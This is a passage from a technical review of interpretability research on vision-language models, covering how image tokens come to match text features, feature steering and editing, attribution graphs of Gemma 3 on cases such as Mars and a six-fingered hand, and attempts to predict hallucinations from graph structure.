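| Kravets and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B with several encoders | Same measures | Late layers |
| Kravets and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B with several encoders | Same measures | At no layer |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-Gemma | Labels of text features fit the class | Between layers 6 and 10 of 19 |
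| *Line of Sight* | LLaVA-NeXT | People describe a feature's pictures and text alike | Gradual rise from layer 8 to layer 24 |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | People find features that combine both | Around layer 20 of 34 |

The measures differ too much to compare exact layers across studies, but most of these studies find a better match in the middle or later layers than in the first ones. Only Yang and colleagues looked at transcoder features, the kind that appear in an attribution graph. If their estimate is right, an analyst tracing Gemma 3 might be able to use text labels for image features in roughly the last two-fifths of the layers, but would have to use pictures to label features in earlier layers.

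### Changing what the model sees

*Line of Sight* used steering to test whether shared features affect the model's answer. The researchers picked two ImageNet classes at random, averaged the residual stream over the image tokens for each class, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added the resulting steering vector to every image token of a new picture. When they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The outdoor setting remained, so the change was fairly specific. About 20 SAE features could reproduce most of the effect of such a vector.

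Next they tried to produce the same changes with directions taken from text. One version used the vectors with which the model scores the class names as output words. Another used the residual-stream vectors that the language model produces at the same layer when given the class names. Neither worked better than random vectors, so in LLaVA-NeXT a picture of pizza does not seem to affect the answer through the text direction for "pizza".

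This result is compatible with the growing share of multimodal features. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers, and zeroing all the image tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. Multimodal features may become common only after the model has extracted most of the information it uses from the image tokens. Coherence is a poor measure of this, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well, but the weaker effect of steering in later layers supports the same interpretation.

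### Adapters trained to match

Kravets and colleagues asked whether an adapter could learn to produce image tokens that fit a text dictionary from the start. They kept the encoder and the language model frozen and trained the adapter, again a single matrix, on two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e_v^l) - e_v^l\rVert_2^2.$$

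The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. The second is the text SAE's error on the image tokens $e_v^l$ at each layer $l$ in a chosen set $M$. Applying the second term to the first five layers gave the best compromise between labels that fit and performance on other tasks.

With this extra loss, the image tokens had errors and sparsity close to those of text from the first layer onward, even in LLaMA. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, the share of pictures with a fitting label roughly tripled on average across layers. It reached 63% on ordinary pictures and 58% on sketches, paintings and other styles that were rare in training. Much of the improvement came in the early layers, where the ordinary adapter did worst.

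The team then used the text dictionary to edit the image tokens. To remove a cat, they subtracted the "cat" direction from the tokens inside the cat's bounding box. To replace it, they added a direction such as "dog" instead. They tested this on 100 photographs, making the edits in the first three layers of the Gemma models or the first two of LLaMA. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it succeeded but introduced invented details, and 2 if it succeeded without them. The average scores for Gemma 2 2B were as follows.

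| Encoder | Remove, ordinary adapter | Remove, with SAE loss | Replace, ordinary adapter | Replace, with SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Kravets and colleagues report that the DINOv2 model improves on the best earlier methods by 35% for removal and 47% for replacement. Those methods edit features inside CLIP and scored 1.06 and 0.99. These gains don't measure how much the SAE loss itself contributed, and the table shows that this contribution is far larger for DINOv2.

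The 35% gain comes mainly from adding fewer invented details, not from removing more objects. The best earlier method removed the object in 95 of 100 cases and the new one in 96, but the earlier method added invented details in 84 of those cases, compared with 49 for the new one. For replacement, however, successful edits rose from 65 to 87.

Replacement is also a better test than removal of whether a text feature has the right effect. A removal counts as successful if the description merely leaves out the object's name, which can happen if the edit just damages the image tokens. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. When they added "dog", it described a dog on the couch and kept the pillow. A random direction might also have removed the cat from the description, but it is very unlikely to have produced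 a dog.

CLIP's image tokens may still match text features despite its poor results. The edits changed only the tokens inside the object's box, and CLIP often represents an object at tokens elsewhere in the picture. Editing every token did change the answers, but it also made the model describe things that weren't there.

The SAE loss lowered scores on some benchmarks, depending on the language model. On GQA, for example, the percentages of correct answers without and with the loss were as follows:

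| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 49.6 → 44.2 | 41.3 → 44.5 |
| DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 41.0 → 51.6 |
| I-JEPA | 40.5 → 39.2 | 44.9 → 42.4 | 39.6 → 44.5 |

Scores fell for every combination with Gemma and rose for every combination with LLaMA. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed, although most scores fell for Gemma 2 2B and rose for LLaMA. LLaMA's ordinary image tokens also never came to fit the text dictionary. Its ordinary adapter may therefore have produced tokens that were hard for the language model to use, and the SAE loss may have steered training towards a better solution.

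Kravets and colleagues present the steering results as causal evidence that image tokens lie in the space described by the text dictionary. This holds for the models they trained, but the results aren't evidence about ordinary models, which are trained without the extra loss. That loss rewards low reconstruction error, so a low error shows only that the training worked. The fitting labels and successful edits are more informative because the loss didn't reward them. They show that once an adapter produces tokens the text SAE can reconstruct, the features often have the right meaning and effect.

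Without the SAE loss, as in ordinary models, the same edits mostly failed. Text directions also failed in *Line of Sight*. However, Kravets and colleagues used the same steering strength for both kinds of adapter, so the edits would have been relatively weaker if the ordinary adapter produced image tokens with much longer vectors. Repeating the test with a strength proportional to each vector's length would show how much this matters.

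Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, went further and trained individual features to match. Their system connects frozen DINOv2 and Vicuna models through a sparse encoder that pictures and text share. For a batch of $N$ pictures with captions, they record how strongly each feature responds to each picture and to each caption, standardise the responses as $\tilde{R}_B$ and $\tilde{R}_T$, and compute

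$$C = \frac{1}{N}\,\tilde{R}_B^{\top}\tilde{R}_T.$$

The entry $C_{kk}$ is the correlation between feature $k$'s responses to the pictures and to their captions. Part of the training loss pushes these entries towards 1 and all the others towards 0. A "dog" feature that fires on both photographs and captions is therefore a result of this training, so *SAVERA* doesn't show that ordinary models have one. But $C_{kk}$ can also be computed for features trained without this loss. Measuring it for the transcoder features of Gemma 3, with pictures and captions in separate prompts, would give the count of shared features per layer that Yang and colleagues' study lacks.

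Matching image features more closely to text features also appeared to lose some visual information in this system. Shen and colleagues tested how much information about a picture they could recover before and after adapting its features to language. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% for spatial relations and from 66.6% to 59.8% for recognising objects. With the adapted features alone, the system scored 0.501 on a standard measure of caption quality, slightly below the 0.511 of an ordinary adapter. It reached 0.562 only with an added module that combined the adapted features with the original visual ones. A model that described pictures entirely in text features might lose details for which text has no good feature.

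### Why the match comes late

A simple adapter can turn an image encoder's output into tokens that match text features early in the language model. Kravets and colleagues trained adapters that were single matrices, like the one in Venhoff and colleagues' model, and with the right loss these produced tokens that fitted the text dictionary from the first layer. Ordinary training doesn't reward an early match, since the model only has to predict the right words at the end. Keeping the language model frozen can't fully explain a late match either, because Gemma 3 learned from pictures during pretraining and Yang and colleagues still saw joint features only in its later layers.

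Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the encoder's output fits the middle and later layers of a language model better than the early ones. The early layers of a text model have to assemble words from pieces, such as "sky" and "scraper", and work out which meaning of a word applies. An image token has no spelling, and the encoder has already largely recognised the object. This is consistent with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens in early layers most resemble text vectors from the middle of the model. However, the labels in Kravets and colleagues' trained models did fit in early layers, so those layers must have some suitable features. Ordinary image tokens probably make little use of them.

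The dictionary could also make the match seem to begin at a later layer than it does. Suppose an early-layer image token combines content that text features describe well with a large offset common to all image tokens. A text SAE was not trained on that offset, so its reconstruction error would be high and it might activate many irrelevant features, even if the content matched perfectly. As later layers added more content, the offset would make up a smaller part of the vector and the match would seem to appear. To check for this, one could subtract the average image vector at each layer, add the average text vector and run the SAE again.

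The dictionary probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since *Line of Sight* also found the trend in neurons. But the dictionary could easily shift the layer where matches seem to begin, so there is little reason to treat layer 18 or layer 20 as a fixed boundary.

Another simple experiment would test whether image tokens skip the early stages of text processing. One could apply the text SAE from every layer, not just the matching one, to the image tokens at every layer, after rescaling the vectors to the length each SAE expects. If image tokens at layer 2 fit the SAE from layer 12 much better than the SAE from layer 2, they already match text features, but those of a later layer. If image tokens fit none of the SAEs until layer 18, the model takes until then to express a picture in the features it uses for text.

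## What attribution graphs of Gemma 3 have shown

Yang and colleagues used attribution graphs to explain four answers from Gemma 3 4B. The model named a planet, named an animal, completed a sum shown in a picture and miscounted the fingers on a hand. The researchers labelled the features in each answer's graph and grouped those that seemed to do the same job. The link between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members. They call the simplified graph a circuit.

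### Mars

Given a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", Gemma 3 continues with "Mars". The path in the attribution graph starts with features for planets in general, which feed more specific features. These lead to a single feature that combines the planet's appearance with the word "Mars". This feature contributes more to the score of "Mars" than any other feature does.

Yang and colleagues interpret the feature as a shared concept of Mars, and it may be one. But language models also have features that prepare the next word, such as the "say Austin" features in Lindsey and colleagues' text example. A "say Mars" feature would fire after either a picture or a description of Mars, because the model is about to write the same word in both cases. Knowing where the feature fires would help tell the two apart. A concept of Mars should fire on the image tokens that show the planet,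 while a "say Mars" feature should fire only at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues don't say where the feature fired.

In the lower-middle layers, the planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. Yang and colleagues compare this to how people associate one idea with another. They consider the association purely visual because the text doesn't mention spacecraft. However, the text contains the word "planet", so their argument works only if these features fired on image tokens, which receive no information from the text that follows them.

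The label "space shuttle" may also be too narrow. Photographs of shuttles in orbit often show a black sky and the curved edge of a planet. A feature that responds to that scenery would have shuttle pictures among its strongest examples and would also fire on Mars. Testing the feature on a photograph of a shuttle on a runway would help settle this. Yang and colleagues don't report turning the feature off, so its effect on the answer is unknown.

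### The sea otter

This case has two graphs, one for each token of the animal's name. The first explains the model's prediction of "sea", which had a probability above 90%. For the second, the researchers added "sea" to the prompt and traced "otter".

A feature for sea lions was strongly active in the second graph. It also appeared in the first, whose prompt did not contain "sea", so it can't depend on that word. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the similar appearance of sea lions and sea otters, and suggest that the language model may have a purely visual space of features. But both animals are also marine mammals, and the feature could just as well reflect that. Separating the two explanations would require a picture of something that looks like an otter but is unrelated to it, such as a floating log.

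The sea lion feature favours "lion" as the next token, so it should raise the score of "sea" but not of "otter". The two graphs could also be used to check this, but Yang and colleagues don't report how strongly, or in which direction, the feature affected either token.

Another feature fired on pictures of animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers. These animals look very different, so language may have shaped the feature. But they also all live on the sea floor, which could explain the feature instead. A feature based on names should fire on a sea horse but not on a crab.

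The graph also contained a feature for a stretch of the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. Yang and colleagues call it a knowledge feature. The feature might help the model identify the animal from the surrounding coast, or the model might recognise the otter first and then recall its habitat. The edges into the feature could distinguish these possibilities, but the published description doesn't include those edges.

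### A sum in a picture

In Yang and colleagues' addition case, the picture shows an unfinished equation, such as 1 + 2. In the lower layers, the image tokens activated features for numerals, including one for numbers between 0 and 5. Other features responded to groups of three objects and to charts, where the heat map was roughly centred on the 3 on the axis. In the middle and upper layers, the researchers found a group of features for mathematical operations.

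Yang and colleagues interpret this trace in two ways. In the main text, they say that the model seems to do part of the sum with visual features, because features for the answer, 3, appear in the intermediate layers. In the supplement, they suggest that the features for mathematical operations carry out the addition in terms of meaning. Both interpretations could be true, but the trace doesn't establish either one. They acknowledge that they find it hard to distinguish features that perform a calculation from those that represent its result. A visual "3" feature could become active after the model has found the answer in another way.

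Turning off the operation features would test whether the visual "3" features depend on them. Larger numbers would also make a better test. The model has probably seen 1 + 2 = 3 so often that it can recall the answer, and a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 covers both the numbers being added and their total. With 14 + 23, a feature for 37 would be much harder to explain as a response to the digits in the picture.

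### The hand with six fingers

In the last case, the picture shows a hand with six fingers and the text reads "The number of fingers in the image is". Gemma 3 answers "5". Errors like this are common. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and found that they counted correctly 17% of the time on average.

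Yang and colleagues give two accounts of the error. In the main text, they attribute it to both the encoder and competition between features in the language model. They say the encoder's output strongly emphasises hands in general, and the language model amplifies this emphasis. Hand features then activate features for "five", while visual features for "6" are "suppressed toward the level of unrelated numbers".

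In the supplement, they report that the graph contains no feature for six or for six objects. They found a direct path from the image tokens through features for 5 to the output "5". This path seems to depend on a visual feature that combines the appearance of a hand with the number five, not on the general concept "hand". They leave open whether the encoder or the language model is at fault, but they lean towards the encoder when discussing the addition case. In that case, features for groups of three showed that the encoder can pass on information about number, and they found nothing similar for the six fingers.

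If features for "6" were active before other features suppressed them, the language model must have received information about the sixth finger. If no such feature was active, the encoder may have lost that information, or the language model may have received it without turning it into a count.

The wording in the main text may refer to the model's output scores. According to the supplement, the token "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. A low score could also mean that nothing raised it, so it is not evidence of suppression. Demonstrating suppression would require finding a feature with a negative edge to a "6" feature or to the token "6".

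We can't conclude much from the missing feature either. An attribution graph includes only active features, so a "6" feature that others had suppressed to zero would be missing too. Pruning can also remove an active "6" feature, because it weights each feature's influence by the probabilities of the output tokens. If the model gives "5" nearly all the probability, a feature that only raises "6" gets almost no weight, and pruning will probably remove it. A graph that explains the difference between the scores of "6" and "5" would avoid this problem.

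The transcoders may also have no feature for six objects. Researchers could check this by tracing Gemma 3 on a picture of six mugs that it counts correctly. If that graph has no "six" feature either, they can't conclude anything about the encoder from the feature's absence in the finger graph.

The feature for a hand and the number five needs a similar check. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model recalls how many fingers a hand has instead of counting them. That would be right if the feature also fires on a closed fist. If it fires on a five-armed starfish, it may respond to groups of five, and the model may have miscounted the fingers.

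The upper layers also contained features for the number 2, which were activated by the hand and by features for saying a number. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because hands come in pairs.

### Finding where the sixth finger gets lost

An experiment could settle whether the error arises in the encoder or the language model. Researchers would use several hundred pictures of different hands, each in versions with four, five, six and seven fingers. For every picture, they would record the encoder's output, the 256 vectors from the adapter, and the residual stream at the last text token. They would then train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the number of fingers from these recordings, and test them on hands not used in training. Several finger counts are needed because a probe could otherwise learn to detect signs of editing instead of counting fingers.

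| Where a probe can read the number of fingers | Probable source of the error |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | The encoder |
| In the encoder's output only | The adapter, which averages blocks of 16 patches |
| In the adapter's output, but not at the last text token | The language model doesn't carry the count to the answer |
| At all three points | The language model has the count but gives another answer |

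In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) similarly probed the last text token in four models from the InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL families, using pictures of one to nine simple objects. Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 80%, but the smallest model itself answered correctly less than 30% of the time. In such cases, the language model often seems to have the right count at the position where it produces the answer.

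A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so El-Shangiti and colleagues tried steering the smallest model. They changed the residual stream $x$ at the last token to

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\rVert_2},$$

where $w_y$ is the probe's direction for the correct count, $w_{\hat{y}}$ is its direction for the model's own answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. RMS$(x)$ scales the change to the size of the activations. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions never helped and made the model worse at higher strengths. This shows that the direction affects the answer. It doesn't show that the model already had the right count, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction.

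Their pictures also had no familiar number for the model to fall back on, such as the five fingers of a hand. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on subjects that do have a familiar number, using 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture shows the subject as usual and the other shows it with an unusual number of parts, such as a hand with seven fingers. Sixteen models, including Gemma 3 4B, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. When the models were wrong on the altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time.

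Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to recognise the subject in the picture and then recall the usual number. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a visual hand feature led to "5".

In another test, Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points, while the share of answers giving the usual number fell by 4.8. Each question had four options, so accuracy would have risen by only about 1.6 points if the models had just avoided the usual number and guessed among the other three. An instruction can't restore anything the encoder has lost, so at least some of the evidence the models had failed to use must have been available to their language models.

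The results for Gemma 3 itself are less clear. When Gemma 3 4B answered correctly, attention from its last token to the altered parts was 19.6% higher than when it answered incorrectly. Increasing attention to those parts raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, or about 11 pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings using the same pictures, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

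The two larger Gemma 3 models provide stronger evidence that the errors come from the language model rather than the encoder. They did worse than the 4B version on altered pictures, although all three use the same frozen encoder. If the 4B model's correct answers weren't just lucky guesses, the larger models must have failed to use information that the encoder passed on. However, this result covers all kinds of subjects, so the encoder may still represent a sixth finger poorly.

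If a probe finds the sixth finger in the adapter's output, the next step would be to find where the language model goes wrong. *Counting Circuits* (2026) used activation patching on 100 pairs of pictures of black dots to follow counts through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In layers below 15, the count information was mainly in the image tokens, and correct numbers began to appear among the ten most likely outputs between layers 19 and 26. The method needs an adjustment for hands, because Gemma 3 may answer "5" for both five and six fingers, so swapping image tokens between the two pictures might not change the answer. Copying activations from a picture that the model correctly counts as six into the run on the six-fingered hand, one layer at a time, could show at which layers they can still change the answer.

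The number of layers may matter too. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found that in models fine-tuned to give the count directly, image tokens stopped affecting the answer at a layer that depended on the number of objects.

Attention could also be the cause. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a picture and a model's prior knowledge. They found a small set of attention heads that affect the outcome. Some control the flow of information, while others write the answer token directly into the residual stream. Yang and colleagues' graph wouldn't reveal such a cause, because it freezes attention.

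### Changing Mars to Earth

The traces above describe what the features seem to do. To test whether they cause the answer, Yang and colleagues tried to make the model identify Mars as Earth. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model the same text, "This is the planet", once with a picture of Mars and once with a picture of Earth, and traced both answers.
2. They picked out groups of visual features for Mars in the first graph and for Earth in the second.
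3. They ran the Mars prompt again, suppressing the middle-layer Mars features and activating the Earth features.
4. They looked at which features became active in later layers and what the model answered.

For each feature they changed, the update to the residual stream was

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d.$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation in the Mars run, $v$ is the value the researchers chose, and $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. For example, if they set a Mars feature with an activation of 6 to 0, the update subtracts $6d$. If they set an inactive Earth feature to 5, the update adds $5d$.

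The later features and the final answer all changed to ones related to Earth. This is Yang and colleagues' best evidence that their circuits affect the model's output, but it has several weaknesses.

Yang and colleagues ran the test on the replacement model, not on Gemma 3 itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, on text, a replacement model without error corrections often predicts a different next token from the original model. Yang and colleagues could apply the same update to the original Gemma 3, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they tested their circuits in Claude itself.

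They also judged the effect by inspecting the results. They don't report how much the probability of "Earth" increased, how often the swap worked, or what happens when the Mars features are only suppressed. That last control matters because Earth may well be the most likely answer to "This is the planet" when the model has no useful picture. Changing Mars to Saturn would be more convincing, as would showing that random features of similar strength don't have the same effect.

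Random controls matter because changing many features together can have unexpected effects. Zhou (2026) found in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* that changing one set of SAE features could modestly improve Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning. Changing two sets together altered its answers in large, unintended ways and lowered accuracy, even when Zhou controlled for the overall size of the change to the features.

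Yang and colleagues also chose the groups by hand, and another team might have grouped the features differently. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for text models. It groups features by how they respond to the input and affect the output, then uses a language model to describe each group and score the descriptions. Applying a method like this to the Mars and Earth graphs would show how much the result depends on the analysts' choices.

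Even a perfect swap would test only a simple part of the circuit. In the Dallas example, Claude had to use the swapped-in state to find that state's capital. In the Mars example, the researchers added features for Earth and the model said "Earth". Asking for the planet's position from the Sun would be a harder test, because the answer should change from fourth to third.

Yang and colleagues report that changing selected groups of features in one replacement model changed the answer to one prompt. This supports a much narrower claim than the one in their abstract, which says their framework "proves these circuits are causal and controllable". The main text refers readers to the appendix for detailed intervention experiments, but the supplement contains only traces. They report no interventions on the sea otter, addition or finger circuits.

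### How many cases support each claim

Yang and colleagues also draw general conclusions about how Gemma 3 processes pictures. Most of these depend on one or two published cases.

| Claim | Published cases that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The model keeps visual and text features separate through many layers | Mars and the sea otter |
| The two merge only in higher layers, from around layer 20 | Mars supports this; the addition case suggests an exception |
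| The model does arithmetic partly with visual features | One addition example |
| Miscounting comes from the encoder and from competition between features | One picture of a hand |
| The circuits cause the model's answers | One swap, from Mars to Earth |

The claim about separate features has the most support, but neither case shows whether the features respond to appearance or meaning. Late merging is plausible for whole objects, since the joint Mars feature comes after more general visual ones. Yang and colleagues note that the numeral features in the addition case suggest an earlier merger for simple content. Digits may be a special case, because a picture of a "3" is itself writing.

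The arithmetic claim is the weakest, since one small sum can't show whether the model calculated or remembered the answer. The finger case shows a plausible path from a hand to "5", but not where the information about the sixth finger was lost.

### Later traces

Yang and colleagues presented their work in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the four cases.

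The closest follow-up, by Damianos and colleagues, also studied Gemma 3 4B. They traced words in captions of everyday photographs and found that nouns and adjectives depended on a few image regions, usually ones that matched the word. This supports the idea that a graph can connect part of a picture to a word in the answer. They didn't repeat the planet, otter, addition or finger traces, so their results don't test Yang and colleagues' explanations of those answers.

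There don't yet seem to be any published transcoder graphs for other adapter-based vision models. *Tracing the Evidence* can follow the influence of image tokens through a model's written reasoning to its final answer, which Yang and colleagues' one-token graphs don't do. But it scores links between whole tokens, so it could show that the tokens covering a hand affected the answer "5", but not whether they did so through a feature for hands or one for groups of five.

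Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a good model for a first replication because KokosDev's transcoders already cover it. *Counting Circuits* also measured where the model represents the number of dots in a picture, so researchers could check whether an attribution graph contains counting features at the same layers and positions.

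## Tests of visual grounding and hallucination with transcoders

Yang and colleagues judged their swap from Mars to Earth by looking at the output. Damianos and colleagues, also using Gemma 3 4B, tried to measure how well transcoders find the parts of an image that lead the model to produce a word. They removed the image patches that the transcoders marked as important and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination, meaning an answer that the image doesn't support.

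### A score for each image patch

The method starts from one target word, such as "dog" in a caption. It scores the features with

$$S = \sum_{l,i} f_i^{(l)}\,\big(d_i^{(l)} \cdot \nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the word's logit, $f_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $l$, and $d_i^{(l)}$ is its decoder direction. The gradient $\nabla_{h^{(l)}} y$ describes how $y$ changes with small changes in the MLP's output $h^{(l)}$. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation raises the logit of "dog" by 0.1, the feature contributes 0.4. A patch's score is the sum of the contributions of all features in all layers at the matching image token.

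This score is cruder than an attribution graph. It counts some effects twice, because the gradient at layer 5 includes effects that pass through the MLP at layer 10, and the score also counts layer 10's output. It covers only MLP outputs, so it omits anything attention carries directly from the adapter's vectors to the text.

The individual features also disappear from the patch score. At each layer, the sum of activations times decoder directions is the dictionary's reconstruction of the MLP output, $\hat{h}$, minus the decoder bias $b$. The score of patch $p$ is therefore

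$$S_p = \sum_{l} \big(\hat{h}_p^{(l)} - b^{(l)}\big) \cdot \nabla_{h_p^{(l)}}\, y.$$

Damianos and colleagues compare transcoders with SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs, which the two reconstruct almost equally well (average FVU of 0.049 for the transcoders and 0.048 for the SAEs). If both reconstructed the outputs perfectly and had the same biases, every patch would get the same score from each. Any difference in which patches score highest must therefore come from their errors and biases, not from how they divide the computation into features. Those errors could still change the ranking when many patches have similar scores.

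A simple baseline would skip the dictionaries and multiply the gradient by the real MLP output. Damianos and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear whether either dictionary improves on it.

### Removing the highest-scoring patches

The researchers used photographs from Flickr30K and mostly traced nouns and adjectives. They set the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches to zero and measured

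$$\Delta p = p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{ablated}}, \qquad \Delta H = H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{ablated}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target word and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. If the patches mattered, the word should become less likely and the entropy should rise, so $\Delta p$ should be positive and $\Delta H$ negative.

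Damianos and colleagues say that removing the transcoders' patches had larger and more stable effects than removing the SAEs' patches, and that the transcoders' patches matched the word better. They describe the advantage as clearest with 5 or 10 patches. They support these claims only with example figures, and don't give averages over a test set, the number of pictures tested or results for random patches. The examples show that transcoders can do better on some pictures, but showing that their effects are more stable would require the spread of results over many pictures.

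A text study, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), reports a similar deletion test in full. It removed sentences in order of importance and measured the area under the resulting curve. This area is smaller when the most important sentences are removed first. On two datasets, its graph method beat a simpler way of assigning importance in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The same measurement would work for image patches, with separate curves for transcoders, SAEs, the gradient baseline and random patches.

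It would also help to run the reverse test on a caption by keeping the ten chosen patches, removing the other 246 and checking whether the model still writes "dog". *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that removing the most important terms in an image encoder lowered performance, while keeping only those terms largely preserved it.

How the researchers remove a patch also affects the result. Damianos and colleagues don't specify whether they set pixels or image tokens to zero. Zeroing pixels would put a black square in the picture and change many of the encoder's outputs. Zeroing an image token would leave the other tokens unchanged, but they may still carry information about the removed region.

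Either way, the model may respond to the strange input as well as to the missing information. To address this problem, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and those interventions produce states that the model encountered in training. Zeroed patches probably fail the second condition in Gemma 3. Replacing them with tokens from another photograph would be less artificial, although the combined picture would still be unusual.

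### Questions that don't need the picture

Damianos and colleagues also ran a control called False Visual Grounding, in which they paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photographs, then scored and removed patches as before. The chosen patches had no clear connection to the answer, and removing them changed almost nothing (both $\Delta p$ and $\Delta H$ were close to zero). The attribution graphs showed very few links between the image tokens and the answer.

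The control makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation. If zeroing ten patches had made any answer less probable, the arithmetic answers should have become less probable too. The control also shows that the tracing method doesn't always connect the picture to the answer.

However, the control doesn't test whether transcoders are better than SAEs, because it includes only transcoders. It may also be a weak test of the transcoders themselves. When the photograph comes before the question, the same features are active on its tokens whether the model is asked for a caption or a sum. Only the gradient changes, and it doesn't come from the dictionary. Any method that multiplies activations by gradients might pass this control, as long as Gemma 3 ignores the picture when it adds 20 and 30.

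The small changes in probability may also hide larger changes inside the model. Suppose Gemma 3 gives "50" a probability of 99.9%. If removing patches lowered its logit by 2 relative to the alternatives, the probability would fall only to 99.3%. The same change would take a caption word from 50% to 12%. Reporting changes in the logit would avoid this problem.

A stricter control would use two words from the same caption. In a photograph of a dog on grass, removing the patches chosen for "dog" should lower the model's score for "dog" much more than its score for "grass", and removing those chosen for "grass" should do the opposite. The picture, the task and the number of removed patches would stay the same, so a general sensitivity to missing patches couldn't explain the result.

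### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

Damianos and colleagues studied hallucination using questions from *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024), a dataset designed to provoke false answers. Some questions assume something untrue about the picture, some ask for information it doesn't contain, and others require close inspection, such as counting. The researchers took 150 of Gemma 3's answers, 100 that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated and 50 that it had labelled as correct.

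They report no human check of these labels. Wang and colleagues found that their own Gemini-based automatic judge agreed with human raters 95.3% of the time. Random errors at a rate of 4.7% would mostly weaken any pattern in the graphs, but a judge that favoured longer or more cautious answers could create one.

Damianos and colleagues then described the graph behind each answer with five measures:

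- path depth, the average number of nodes along a path;
- layer span, the number of layers a path covers;
- token distance, the number of positions between the two ends of a path;
- contribution entropy, which is higher when activation is spread over more features;
- top feature share, the fraction of total activation that belongs to the most active feature.

The averages for the two groups were very close.

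| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | 3.1382 | 3.1293 | −0.3% |
| Layer span | 32.2984 | 32.3369 | +0.1% |
| Token distance | 69.5565 | 64.4596 | −7.3% |
| Contribution entropy | 3.7479 | 3.7052 | −1.1% |
| Top feature share | 0.0502 | 0.0531 | +5.8% |

Damianos and colleagues report that the last three differences are significant at $p < 0.01$. They don't say whether they compared 150 answers or the much larger number of paths within them. Paths from the same answer resemble one another, so treating them as independent would make the differences seem more certain than they are.

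Even if the differences are real, they are small. With natural logarithms, the two entropies correspond to activation spread evenly over about 42 and 41 features. The layer span has almost no room to vary because both averages are near the maximum for a 34-layer model. In text models, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that correct answers tended to have deeper graphs than unfaithful ones, but here the depths differ by less than a hundredth of a node.

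The researchers combined the five measures in a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability that each answer is hallucinated. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests the model only on answers left out of its training data. The model reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a random classifier.

An AUC of 0.68 means that, given one hallucinated and one correct answer, the classifier ranks the hallucinated one as more suspicious 68% of the time. Guessing should give 0.50 on average, so the 0.55 reflects chance variation in a small sample. With 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 0.59 to 0.77 for the classifier, so the measures probably carry some information, but the range is too wide to show precisely how much.

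The classifier would make a poor hallucination detector. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hallucinated and correct answers, was 0.60. If it did equally well on both, it would catch 60 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flag 20 of the 50 correct answers. Three-quarters of the flagged answers would then be hallucinations, compared with two-thirds of all the answers. Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary and don't claim that the classifier competes with other detectors.

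### Answer length and question type

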